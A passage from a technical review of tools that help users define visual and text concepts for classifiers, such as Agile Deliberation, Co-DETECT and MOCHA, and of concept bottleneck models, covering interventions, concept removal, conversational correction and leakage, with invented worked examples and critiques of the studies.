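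A cluster of similar pictures may still raise several unrelated questions, so the tool takes 25 images from the chosen cluster and has the VLM classify each one. It then tells the VLM to suppose that the user disagrees and to describe, in one sentence, a gap in the definition that could explain the disagreement. If the VLM finds no plausible gap, it writes no sentence. The tool turns the sentences into embeddings and looks for at least five that are close together, loosening the similarity threshold until it finds them. The images behind those sentences become the next batch. For example, the user might see five dishes that all raise the question of how much creamy sauce is too much.

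The researchers had two reasons not to use margin sampling, which picks the images the model is least certain about. Margin sampling needs a probability for each image, and a VLM that answers a prompt does not supply reliable probabilities. The VLM may also be confident about an image that people find ambiguous, or unsure about one that they find obvious. It might be unsure about a blurred photograph of an apple, but labelling that image would not help the user decide what counts as healthy food. It might be confident about a sharp photograph of a Caesar salad, even though the user's definition includes salads and excludes mayonnaise.

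This argument is plausible, but the study does not test it, because the researchers evaluated the whole tool without comparing ways of choosing images. The method also relies on the VLM to generate the ambiguities, so if the VLM does not generate a distinction that matters to the user, that distinction may not appear in any batch.

### "Healthy food" through two rounds

After labelling a batch, the user sees her labels next to the model's decisions and reasons. Where her label differs from the model's decision, she writes a short explanation, such as "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope". A language model expands these remarks into full sentences and writes five new versions of the definition. The tool keeps the three versions that agree best with her labels on the current batch, then adopts the one with the highest F1 score on all her labels so far. She can then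 edit the text by hand.

The following example starts from the paper's definition of healthy food, but the images, labels and new wordings are invented. It includes only two new versions of the definition per round.

In round 1, the user sees five salads with a mayonnaise dressing. She accepts two with a light drizzle and rejects three with a thick layer. In round 2, she sees five juices and smoothies. She accepts two and rejects three that contain added sugar.

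| Round | Version of the definition | F1 on this batch | F1 on all labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged: any mayonnaise rules a dish out | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Creamy dressings are fine on salads | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | A light drizzle is fine, a thick layer is not | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Unchanged from round 1: all fresh juices and smoothies count | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Also rule out drinks with added sugar | 1.00 | 1.00 |
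| 2 | Rule out any added sugar, cream or sauce | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Both new versions in round 2 fit the five drinks perfectly. The stricter one would also reject the two lightly dressed salads that the user accepted in round 1, which lowers its score across all ten labels to 0.67, so the tool keeps the version about drinks. Checking against old labels prevents a new sentence from accidentally undoing an earlier decision.

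The same check can also favour a definition the user no longer agrees with. Suppose that by round 2 she has become stricter and would now reject even a light drizzle. The last version in the table now matches what she means, but the tool picks the other because her two old labels count against it. The procedure adds new labels to the old ones without asking her to review the old ones, so concept evolution still causes a problem in a tool designed to support it. She can correct the text by hand if she notices. Structured labelling would have let her relabel the lightly dressed salads by moving them as a group.

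### What the study found

The study's nine participants each completed two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one in which they searched for borderline images and rewrote the prompt themselves. They spent about 45 minutes of each session on the definition before labelling the test images. Each person worked on a different concept in each session, because someone who has already decided what healthy food means cannot start afresh with a second tool. Comparing the two methods on the same concept therefore means comparing classifiers made by different people.

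The table shows average scores before and after, with standard deviations in brackets for F1. "Before" is the zero-shot classifier, which had only the short initial description.

| Concept and method | F1 before | F1 after | Change in F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.59 (0.06) | +0.11 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.05) | +0.08 | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
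| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 (0.15) | 0.58 (0.10) | +0.10 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.99 → 0.84 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.07) | −0.03 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.92 → 0.79 |

The tool's classifiers also beat *Modeling Collaborator*, which splits the concept automatically, by 0.06 for "paid to play" and 0.08 for "healthy food". This comparison is fairer than the one with manual work because it uses the same people and the same test labels.

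For "healthy food", the groups' starting scores are too different to show which method is better. The tool group started at 0.48 and the manual group at 0.82, so the manual group had much less room for improvement. The starting scores for "paid to play" are closer, but the tool's advantage is only 0.03. If the researchers divided the nine people as evenly as possible, one group had four people and the other had five. With so few people and standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

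Results in an appendix to the paper give another reason for doubt, since the ranking by improvement, the measure the researchers prefer, depends on which model applies the definition. The researchers gave the finished definitions to two smaller VLMs from the Qwen3-VL family. For "paid to play", the handwritten definitions now improved F1 over the short description by 0.15 and 0.12, and those from Agile Deliberation by 0.06 and 0.10. The final scores with Agile Deliberation were still higher, slightly on one model (0.52 against 0.51) and clearly on the other (0.59 against 0.50). The researchers suggest that its definitions are richer and need a more capable model, which may be true.

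Participants labelled the test images after working on their definitions, so the "before" scores measure how far the short description was from what each person meant at the end of the session. For "healthy food", the zero-shot classifier's precision and recall imply that the manual group accepted roughly 2.4 times as many test images as the tool's users did. The manual group may have had a simpler idea of the concept from the start, or 45 minutes of borderline cases may have made the tool's users stricter. For "paid to play", the tool's users accepted about 1.3 times as many images as the manual group, so the tool does not seem to make people stricter in general.

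Participants also read the VLM's explanations while they worked. Some may have shifted their definitions towards the model's, as the Wekinator students shifted theirs towards what their program could learn. This would also raise the F1 score. Having participants label the same images before and after the session could show how much their definitions had changed.

Even with the tool, the average F1 score stayed below 0.6. By the participants' own labels, 43% of the final classifiers' "paid to play" detections were wrong, as were 56% of their "healthy food" detections. The researchers sampled test images the same way *Agile Modeling* did, so the error rate on everyday images could be quite different. Scores fluctuated from round to round but tended to rise, and the sessions ended before it was clear where the scores would level off.

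A perfect score is probably unattainable anyway, because people do not always give the same item the same label. Suppose someone accepts 70 of 200 images, then labels them all again and changes 36 labels, 18 in each direction. Kulesza and colleagues' experts were about this consistent with web pages. The second set of labels would have an F1 score of 52/70, or 0.74, against the first. Participants who label straight after defining a concept should be more consistent than that, but it is still more realistic to compare 0.59 with 0.74 than with 1.

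The tool's clearest benefit was that participants found the work easier and less stressful. They rated the effort needed for good results at 3.11 with the tool and 4.67 by hand, and their stress or annoyance at 1.67 with the tool and 3.00 by hand. Both differences were statistically significant. Ratings for how well they had expressed their ideas (5.56 with the tool, 5.11 by hand) and how easily they could write a comprehensive definition (4.11 and 4.00) did not differ significantly. All nine participants preferred the tool, but the researchers had recruited them within their own organisation, which may have biased them in its favour.

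In the interviews, participants said the tool made borderline cases easier to find. Those who worked by hand ran 7.3 searches on average and often stayed with one kind of borderline case. One person kept looking for healthy food served with fried food. Another said that "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". Users of the tool considered a wider range of questions, such as whether a dish still in preparation counts.

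### Edge cases in text

*Co-DETECT* (2025) presents a similar tool for researchers who classify texts, such as social media posts that may contain hate speech. The user supplies 500 to 1,000 texts and a first draft of the written definition, which social scientists call a codebook. A language model labels every text, rates its confidence in each label and, where confidence is low, writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The program groups similar cases, 10 to 20 at a time, and a second language model writes a more general rule for each group. The user adds the rules she agrees with to the codebook, edits them if necessary and has the model label all the texts again.

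Relabelling the whole collection after each change avoids conflict between early and late labels, since all the labels come from the latest codebook. But the user never labels a set of examples herself, so nothing checks whether the rules match her judgement. *Co-DETECT* also selects cases by the model's stated confidence, which *Agile Deliberation* treats as unreliable, and uses meaning only to group them. It would therefore miss an ambiguous text that the model labels with confidence. Four of the ten people who tested the tool worried that it might overlook edge cases.

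The ten testers brought texts from their own fields, and nine said the tool might help them find cases they had not known about. But five of them had co-authored the paper. Three participants checked 41 texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33.

In a separate test, GPT-4.1 classified texts with a codebook before and after one round of additions. The F1 score rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The last gain was large mainly because the model had rarely recognised positive emotions that the first codebook did not name. The scores measure agreement with the labels in existing datasets, so the test does not show whether the additions would help a user get closer to her own meaning.

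A language model can write borderline examples that aren't in the user's collection. MOCHA, the tool presented in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024), does this after learning readable word patterns from the user's labels. If she labels the restaurant review "Breakfast was delicious" as about the product, the tool may learn that "delicious" or "good" indicates that label. It then changes the sentence as little as possible, so that the new version still fits the pattern but probably needs a different label. One such version is "Breakfast was good but overpriced", which is at least partly about price. Unchanged words appear in grey and new ones in black, so the user can see what might change her decision.

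Eighteen people used MOCHA to label restaurant reviews by topic or passages from tales by emotion. Only one had no experience with machine learning, and four called themselves beginners. They all received the same list of labels for their texts and interpreted the labels in their own way. Training on the generated sentences as well as the real ones improved 16 of the 18 models and raised the average F1 score from 0.52 to 0.72, measured against each person's final labels. Part of the gain may come simply from having more labels to learn from, because the researchers did not compare the generated sentences with an equal number of additional real ones.

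Some participants revised their definitions while labelling. One decided that "service" should include remarks about the staff. Another went back to a sentence labelled "service" and added the label "product", reasoning that for a business such as a doctor's office, the service is the product.

The order in which people read the generated sentences could also affect their labels. One participant labelled a sentence both "sad" and "fearful" because the original version had put a frightening story in their mind, and said that without it they would probably have chosen only "sad". Gebreegziabher and colleagues count this as useful context, but it could equally make labels inconsistent for a classifier that processes each sentence separately.

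## How users correct one prediction or edit the whole model

Suppose a CBM for healthy food gives a plate of oven-baked fish a high score for "fried" and labels it unhealthy. The user can correct this prediction with an intervention, by lowering the "fried" score for that plate. If she finds that the model also treats "white plate" as evidence of healthy food, because most of its training pictures came from one restaurant, she needs to edit the model, for example by setting the weight of "white plate" to zero. A bad edit can cause thousands of wrong labels because it changes how the model classifies other pictures too, while a bad intervention affects only one.

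### Which concept to ask about

Nobody will check 112 attributes for every bird photograph, so a system that wants help has to choose its questions. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the order of the corrections was the same for every image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the model choose a new order each time. For every concept that nobody has checked yet, their method computes

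score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

and asks about the concept with the highest score. The answer replaces the detector's prediction, the model recomputes the label, and the process repeats until the budget for questions runs out.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the detector's prediction. For a concept that is present with probability p, this is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when the detector is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. Influence is the difference between the current label's probability now and its expected probability after the answer, ignoring the sign. To get the expected probability, the method tries each possible answer and weights the results by how likely the detector considers each answer. The researchers rescale uncertainty and influence to run from 0 to 1 and choose α, β and γ by testing on images set aside for the purpose.

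In this example with invented numbers, the model currently gives a dish an 80% probability of being healthy. The largest influence in the data is 0.20, α and β are both 1, and all questions are free.

| Concept | Probability that it is present | "Healthy" if present | "Healthy" if absent | Expected "healthy" | Influence, rescaled | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fried | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
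| Leafy vegetables | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Sugary drink | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The system asks whether the dish is fried. Its prediction about the vegetables is slightly less certain, but neither answer about them would change the label. A sugary drink would change it, but the detector puts the probability of one close to zero. If the user had to phone the restaurant to find out about the frying, and that lowered that question's score by 1, the system would ask about the vegetables first.

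The influence term averages the possible outcomes before comparing them with the current prediction, so a rise and a fall can cancel out. In the phishing example from the background section, learning whether the email mentions an attachment would move the probability of fraud from 0.41 to either 0.73 or 0.35. If the detector's score of −0.7 means a 15% chance that the email mentions one, the weighted average is again 0.41. The influence is then almost zero, although the answer could reverse the label. The uncertainty term can still rank such a question first, and in the researchers' bird-classification tests, using both terms worked better than using either alone.

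Chauhan and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, knee X-rays and chest X-rays. For five questions, they report a gain of 5 to 10% over competing methods in the abstract, and 20 to 25% over any fixed order of questions in the results section. The smaller figure is safer to rely on. A more complex method based on reinforcement learning did slightly better on the knee X-rays after the first few questions, but worse at the start, and on the chest X-rays it never did better than choosing questions at random.

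No people took part, and all the answers came from the datasets' labels. This makes a large difference for the birds. In one photograph, the method selected questions about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. A fixed order selected questions about the bill shape and wing colour, which were easy to see. The model was indeed least certain about the hidden features, but someone with only the photograph, and not the dataset's species labels, would have had to guess them. A birdwatcher who had seen the bird fly could have helped, so the method best suits helpers who know something the image doesn't show.

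The cost term could partly account for this. For the chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and set a cost of 1 for concepts that are very easy to recognise, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. But a concept has the same cost in every image, even though the colour under a bird's tail can be easy to see in one photograph and impossible in another.

### Helpers who make mistakes

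Chauhan and colleagues' method also treats every answer as correct. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop that assumption. Each of their concept detectors can output "present", "absent" or "ask a person", and the label predictor can also pass the final decision to a person. The ideal model would keep the following penalty as low as possible, summed over all concepts and the label:

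- if the model answers, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one
- if it asks a person, λ for the trouble, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

The model should therefore ask only when its chance of being wrong is greater than λ plus the user's chance of being wrong. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a dish is fried and the user is right about frying 90% of the time. The model should ask her if λ is below 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If she is right only 60% of the time, the model should never ask her about a case like this, even if it gives her time no weight (λ = 0).

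To learn when a person is reliable, the model needs that person's answers on training examples whose true values are known. A non-expert who wanted a model adjusted to her mistakes would first have to label a set of examples that somebody else had already labelled correctly. Nobody else could supply the correct labels for "healthy food", because her judgement is the standard.

Pugnana and colleagues used one set of real people's answers, the category labels for 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Answers about concepts came from the dataset and were always correct, but the concepts could not distinguish some categories, such as deer and cats. With λ at zero, the model labelled 82% of the photographs itself and took the human label for the rest, and 98.4% of the resulting labels were correct. With λ at 0.5, accuracy was only 82.9%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's. A version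 that could ask only about concepts reached 90.7%, and one that could ask only for the final label reached 91.9%.

For the bird photographs, the researchers simulated fallible helpers from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded for each attribute. Asking these helpers about concepts brought no measurable benefit overall, though it did help in individual cases. For one sparrow, the system requested answers about only five of the 112 attributes, including the underparts, which were partly behind grass, and the back, which was barely visible. It identified the species correctly only with the simulated answers.

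### Removing concepts from the whole model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied how people edit models. They trained post-hoc CBMs on photographs in which one category always appeared with something irrelevant, such as a cat in every picture of a keyboard. The test pictures of keyboards had no cats, so a model that had learned to treat cats as evidence of keyboards would do badly.

They first checked what an edit could achieve when the misleading concept was already known. Setting its weight to zero for the affected category raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, averaged over ten such situations. This is a small gain, partly because removing a large weight leaves the category with low scores compared with the others, so the model seldom chooses it. The remedy is to multiply the remaining positive weights by

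1 + (total of removed weights / total of remaining weights).

If the model recognises tables by "dog" (weight 3), "chair" (1.2) and "wood" (0.8), removing "dog" lowers the total weight from 5 to 2. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 raises "chair" to 3 and "wood" to 2, which brings the total back to 5. Accuracy reached 75.0% with this adjustment and 85.9% with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on pictures from the new conditions.

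In the user study, nobody told the participants which concept was misleading. The 30 volunteers came from an invitation aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers, so they were not laypeople. For each of nine situations, they saw the categories and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected category, and removed the concepts they thought would stop the model from working well on new pictures. They didn't learn the model's accuracy from before or after their edits until they had finished all nine.

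On average, users removed 3.65 concepts per situation and needed 34 seconds. The researchers compared the users' choices with removing the same number of concepts at random, and with a greedy method that repeatedly removed whichever concept improved test accuracy most. The table gives the accuracy for the affected category. The hybrid model has a second predictor that works directly from the embedding.

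| Edit | Post-hoc CBM | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random removal | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Removal by participants | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Participants' edits improved the model 83% as much as greedy removal did and nearly half as much as fine-tuning did. Unlike the participants, both methods needed labelled pictures from the new conditions. All 30 participants improved the model on average across the nine situations, but only eight improved it in every one. Removing concepts at random made the model slightly worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right concepts to remove, not just from having fewer.

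This is some of the best evidence that people can improve a model through its concepts. It probably applies to non-experts too, since knowing that a cat is not part of a keyboard takes no technical training, but the study didn't test this. The instructions also told participants that something might be wrong and which category to look at, while users of a real classifier would have to notice both themselves. Because the figures cover only the affected category, they don't show whether the edits led the model to mistake other things for keyboards.

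### Why removal can make a model worse

Removing a concept can fail in two ways. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, so the model keeps using it. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it has little other information to base predictions on. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives an example of the first problem. The model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training pictures were in front of water. After background concepts such as "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" were removed, ordinary retraining on the same pictures produced a model that relied on "water". For landbirds, it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

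The CBDebug method uses the rejected concepts to change the training data. A user rejects only the word "beach", but the model's detector for "beach" can score every training picture for that concept. CBDebug then weights each picture so that the rejected concept no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

To find these weights, it makes a copy of the data in which it has shuffled the labels, which breaks any connection between beaches and waterbirds. It trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the real data. If this classifier gives a combination of concept scores and label the probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the picture's weight is

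η / (1 − η).

Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds and 5 of 50 landbirds are on beaches. Shuffling the labels would leave about 25 birds in each of the four combinations of bird type and location.

| Picture | Number in the real data | Expected after shuffling | η | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a beach | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird elsewhere | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 25 |
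| Landbird on a beach | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 25 |
| Landbird elsewhere | 45 | 25 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

In the weighted data, half of the beach pictures show waterbirds, so "beach" no longer helps to predict the label. But the model now depends heavily on ten unusual pictures, which can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters many of the low-weight pictures by blending in an image of a rejected concept. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water without changing the picture's label.

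Six computer science graduate students gave the feedback. Each marked misleading concepts in four models. Two of the models used words as concepts, and two used image patches. One model of each kind classified the birds, and the other distinguished cats from dogs in pictures where the indoor or outdoor setting was misleading. The measure is each model's accuracy on the combination of animal and background it classified worst.

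| Method | Birds, words | Cats and dogs, words | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Removal only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Removal and reweighting | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| CBDebug (all steps) | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Removal alone hurt both models whose concepts were words. These models had only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 patches in the other models, so removal left them with fewer useful concepts. Removing word concepts helped in the keyboard study, but the edits there were narrower. Participants chose from ten concepts for one category and left the rest of the model alone, whereas Enouen and Galhotra removed rejected concepts from the whole model.

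CBDebug improved all four models, but by very different amounts. Its result for the birds with concepts in words varied widely between sessions (the standard deviation was 16 points), and reweighting without blending did slightly better on that model. Two students judged each model. When the concepts were words, they agreed on whether a concept was misleading 51% of the time for the birds and 45% for the cats and dogs. If these figures count the concepts that both students kept as well as those that both rejected, tossing coins would have produced about the same agreement. For image patches, the agreement was 98% for the birds and 82% for the cats and dogs. Perhaps it is easier to see that a patch shows only bamboo than to decide whether a word describes something relevant.

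The researchers had added some background concepts to the lists, which made the students' task easier than finding unknown faults in a real model. They also replaced the students with GPT-3.5, an early language model, which rejected more concepts than the students did. CBDebug still improved the worst result on every dataset where they measured it. On a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, it raised accuracy for the worst-handled group from 8.7% to 51.3%, but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

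### Adding concepts in words

After deployment, a user may also want a model to consider a concept that isn't on its list. In an ordinary CBM this takes a new detector and a new label predictor. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, avoid both with a model called OpenCBM. They train an image classifier whose embeddings match CLIP's, so that each category has a list of weights v in the same space as CLIP's phrases. The user types any phrases she likes, with embeddings t₁, t₂ and so on. The program then finds the numbers α₁, α₂ and so on that make

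α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + …

as close as possible to v. These numbers become the concepts' weights for that category. The part of v that the phrases can't reproduce is the residual. Adding or removing a phrase only means solving for the weights again, with no further training.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the classifier's weights for a species of oriole are v = (3, 2). The user starts with "yellow belly", whose embedding is (1, 0). Its best weight is 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 2). She then adds "black tail", whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The two phrases reproduce v exactly with a weight of 1.5 for "yellow belly" and 2.5 for "black tail". The weight of "yellow belly" has halved, although she didn't touch it and the underlying classifier hasn't changed. Someone who reads the weights as measures of importance could easily conclude, wrongly, that a yellow belly now matters half as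 much.

If the user keeps the residual, her list of phrases explains part of the prediction without changing it. If she drops the residual, the model predicts from her phrases alone. Either way, she doesn't decide how much a concept counts or whether it counts for or against a category, because the program copies both as closely as it can from the trained classifier. For example, adding "deep-fried" to a healthy-food classifier would show how the classifier already treats fried food, but wouldn't let her specify how it should treat it.

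Tan and colleagues simulated users by drawing random phrases from LaBo's list of bird attributes, which has 50 for each of 200 species. With 5% of the list, or about 500 phrases, the model identified 44.1% of the birds correctly. It reached 80.3% with 10% of the list and 82.9% with 20%, close to the full classifier's 83.3%. But even 10% is about 1,000 phrases, more than anyone is going to type. The list also includes "small, black and white spider" and "color of a deep ocean", so part of the accuracy may come from the number of phrases rather than their meaning, as with the random directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

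OpenCBM can also suggest missing concepts by searching a large list for the phrase closest to the residual. For a bird called the yellow-breasted chat, its suggestions included "tree" and "melodious song". The researchers think such suggestions could inspire experts, but one like "melodious song" could also mislead a user into believing that the model detects sound.

It can remove a concept that was never on the list, such as "sky", by subtracting the phrase's direction from every category's weights. To test this, the researchers removed the species' names one at a time. On average, 174 of the 200 species became harder to recognise when their own names were removed, which suggests that the subtraction usually removes the intended concept. The researchers ran no study with users.

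### A language model as label predictor

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets users make corrections in conversation. It keeps the concept detectors but replaces the weighted sum with a language model. An ordinary CBM first narrows the choice to a few candidate categories. The language model then receives the names of the detected concepts, some examples and a description of each candidate, and picks a category.

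In one example, the system mistakes a crested auklet for a rhinoceros auklet, another black seabird. The user can correct the detectors by writing that the eye is white and the bill orange-red. She can also mention a feather that curves forward on the head, which isn't among the model's concepts, or tell the model to compare the whole list of features instead of relying on one or two. Any one of these messages leads to the right answer, but an ordinary CBM can't take the last two as input.

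Without any help from a user, the bird classifier's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. Corrections also helped Chat-CBM more than an ordinary CBM. With 20% of the concepts corrected, Chat-CBM reached 93.8% and the ordinary CBM 81.1%. However, the corrections and the descriptions of the candidate species both came from the dataset's labels for each species, so the language model could get most answers right by finding the description that matched the corrected list.

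For datasets without concept labels, a second language model simulated the user. It was given the correct category and could emphasise, remove or add one concept at a time. Five such changes raised accuracy on photographs of textures from 73.4% to 97.7%. This shows that good hints can improve Chat-CBM's accuracy, but real users need a classifier only when they don't already know the category, and their hints would then be worse.

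The conversational interface makes the model harder to predict. With a weighted sum, a user can calculate the effect of a correction in advance, and the same correction always gives the same result. Nobody can calculate the effect of an instruction such as "focus on the size". He and colleagues also let the language model choose its words partly at random, so the same message could lead to different labels. They could have switched off this randomness, but a small change in wording might still change the answer. The written analysis that accompanies each label may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like a reason.

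The language model can also draw on its own knowledge of birds, so the label no longer depends only on the concepts and weights that a user can inspect. The language model can choose only from the candidates it receives. In the main bird experiment it received two, and the right species was among them for 82.5% of the photographs. If a user's message suggests a third species, the language model can't pick it, because only direct changes to the concept scores produce new candidates.

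An instruction such as "ignore the bird's size" applies only to the conversation in which the user gives it. Adding it to the permanent instructions would edit the whole model. Because nobody can calculate the effects of such an edit, the user would have to check it against labelled examples, as *Agile Deliberation* does with each new version of a definition.

### Editing a profile

Recommendation systems allow a related kind of edit, which is permanent but affects only one person. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender for texts such as scientific papers, modelled on a CBM. The system represents each user by a short list of concepts, which it finds by comparing the sentences in documents she has read with a large stock of phrases. She can mark a concept as wanted or unwanted, rename it, delete it or add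 her own, and the recommendations change accordingly.

The system uses both a concept's name and the user's documents. It assigns sentences from the documents to the concepts they fit best, then represents each concept by a weighted average of its sentences' embeddings. If two people have "fairness" in their profiles, one may therefore get papers about algorithms and the other papers about wages. If the second person renames the concept "fair pay", the system reassigns the sentences and the average changes. Users can thus convey a personal meaning without defining it, but they can't see the average and may not know why a paper appears.

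Mysore and colleagues first tested the edits in simulation, then built an interactive version and tested it with real users, who significantly improved their recommendations by editing their profiles. These users supplied the corrections themselves and judged the results by their own interests, which is closer to specifying "healthy food" than naming a bird is. Recommendation still differs from classification, because a recommender only has to put good items near the top, while a classifier must decide about every item.

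In a large service, an edit to a profile can also fail to affect what the user sees. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a working recommender in which a user's edits keep priority over the interests the system infers. In its randomised experiments, an added interest had more effect when the system changed how it finds, places and ranks items to match. An edit should also leave the user's other preferences unchanged. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) tested this for clothing profiles by adding or removing a colour or a type of garment. Two language models compared the profiles before and after, and judged that at least 98% of the edits had preserved everything else. The test covered only the profile text, and changing one line of it can still change a recommender's other suggestions.

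## When a concept score carries more than its name says

A user who corrects the "time pressure" score expects it to reflect only whether the email hurries the reader. In many CBMs, the score also carries information about the label that its name doesn't cover. This is called leakage, and it can make the model predict the wrong label even when the user's correction is accurate.

In an invented example, a phishing detector uses only one concept, time pressure, which is scored from 0 to 1 and counted as present above 0.5. A colleague's reminder about expenses scores 0.71 and a fraudulent email scores 0.93. Both set a deadline, and the interface shows "time pressure: present" for both. But during training, the label predictor has learned that scores around 0.7 usually belong to genuine emails and scores around 0.9 to fraud. It computes z = 20 × (score − 0.82) and converts z to a probability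 with the logistic function.

| Email | Detector's score | Probability of fraud | Probability after the user sets the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's reminder | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Fraudulent email | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When a user sets the reminder's score to 1, she only confirms what the interface already showed, but the label changes from "legitimate" to "fraudulent". Only their scores, 0.71 and 0.93, distinguished the two emails, and her correction removed that difference.

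Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a similar example with animals. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so the presence of these features doesn't distinguish them. But if the detectors score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the label predictor can compare the two scores to tell cats from dogs.

### How the extra information gets in

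Joint training rewards leakage. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If the detector scored both emails at 0.93, the label predictor could only guess, and its average loss would be 0.693. Lowering the reminder's score to 0.71 raises the average concept loss by 0.135 but cuts the label loss by 0.588. The leaky detector therefore has the lower total loss whenever λ, the weight of the concept loss, is below about 4.4. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knee X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

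*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested for leakage by training knee models with a single concept each. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade. The last row gives the error for a label predictor that uses the true concept values.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
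| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept's score was nearly as good as ten, and much better than the true value of that concept, so the score must have carried information about the rest of the X-ray. The paper concludes that independent training may be the only method that keeps such extra information out of the scores. The sequential models matched or beat the true values on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09, which suggests that their scores also carried a little extra information, though the paper treats them as roughly equal to the true values.

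Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, show that sequential training can leak information. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained detectors for "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a label predictor trained on the two scores distinguished them with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Although the detectors were trained without the labels "odd" and "even", their scores varied with the main differences between the digits' shapes. Any continuous score can leak information in this way, because it reflects how far an input lies from the detector's boundary as well as which side it is on.

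A large weight on a concept is poor evidence that the concept matters. For example, a user who sees a large weight on "is a four" might conclude that the concept helps to identify odd numbers.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had names for only two of them. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Predicting the label from the true values of the two named concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for those concepts also encoded the third. Each score predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

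Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score for a list of concepts:

C = I(label; concepts) / I(label; concepts and input),

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the three-concept example, the two named concepts settle the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave it at fifty-fifty. They supply half a bit of information out of one, so C is 0.5 if the input determines the label fully.

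Mutual information can also define leakage. A concept's score leaks if it shares more information with the label than the concept's true value does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on information theory and tested it on synthetic data. Comparing a concept's score with its true value requires true values, and someone building her own classifier has few of those.

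Mahinpei and colleagues suggest the simpler check of comparing the model's accuracy when it uses continuous scores and when those scores are rounded to yes or no. If rounding makes the model much less accurate, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. A tool could run this check automatically and prompt the user to add another concept.

### What the remedies cost

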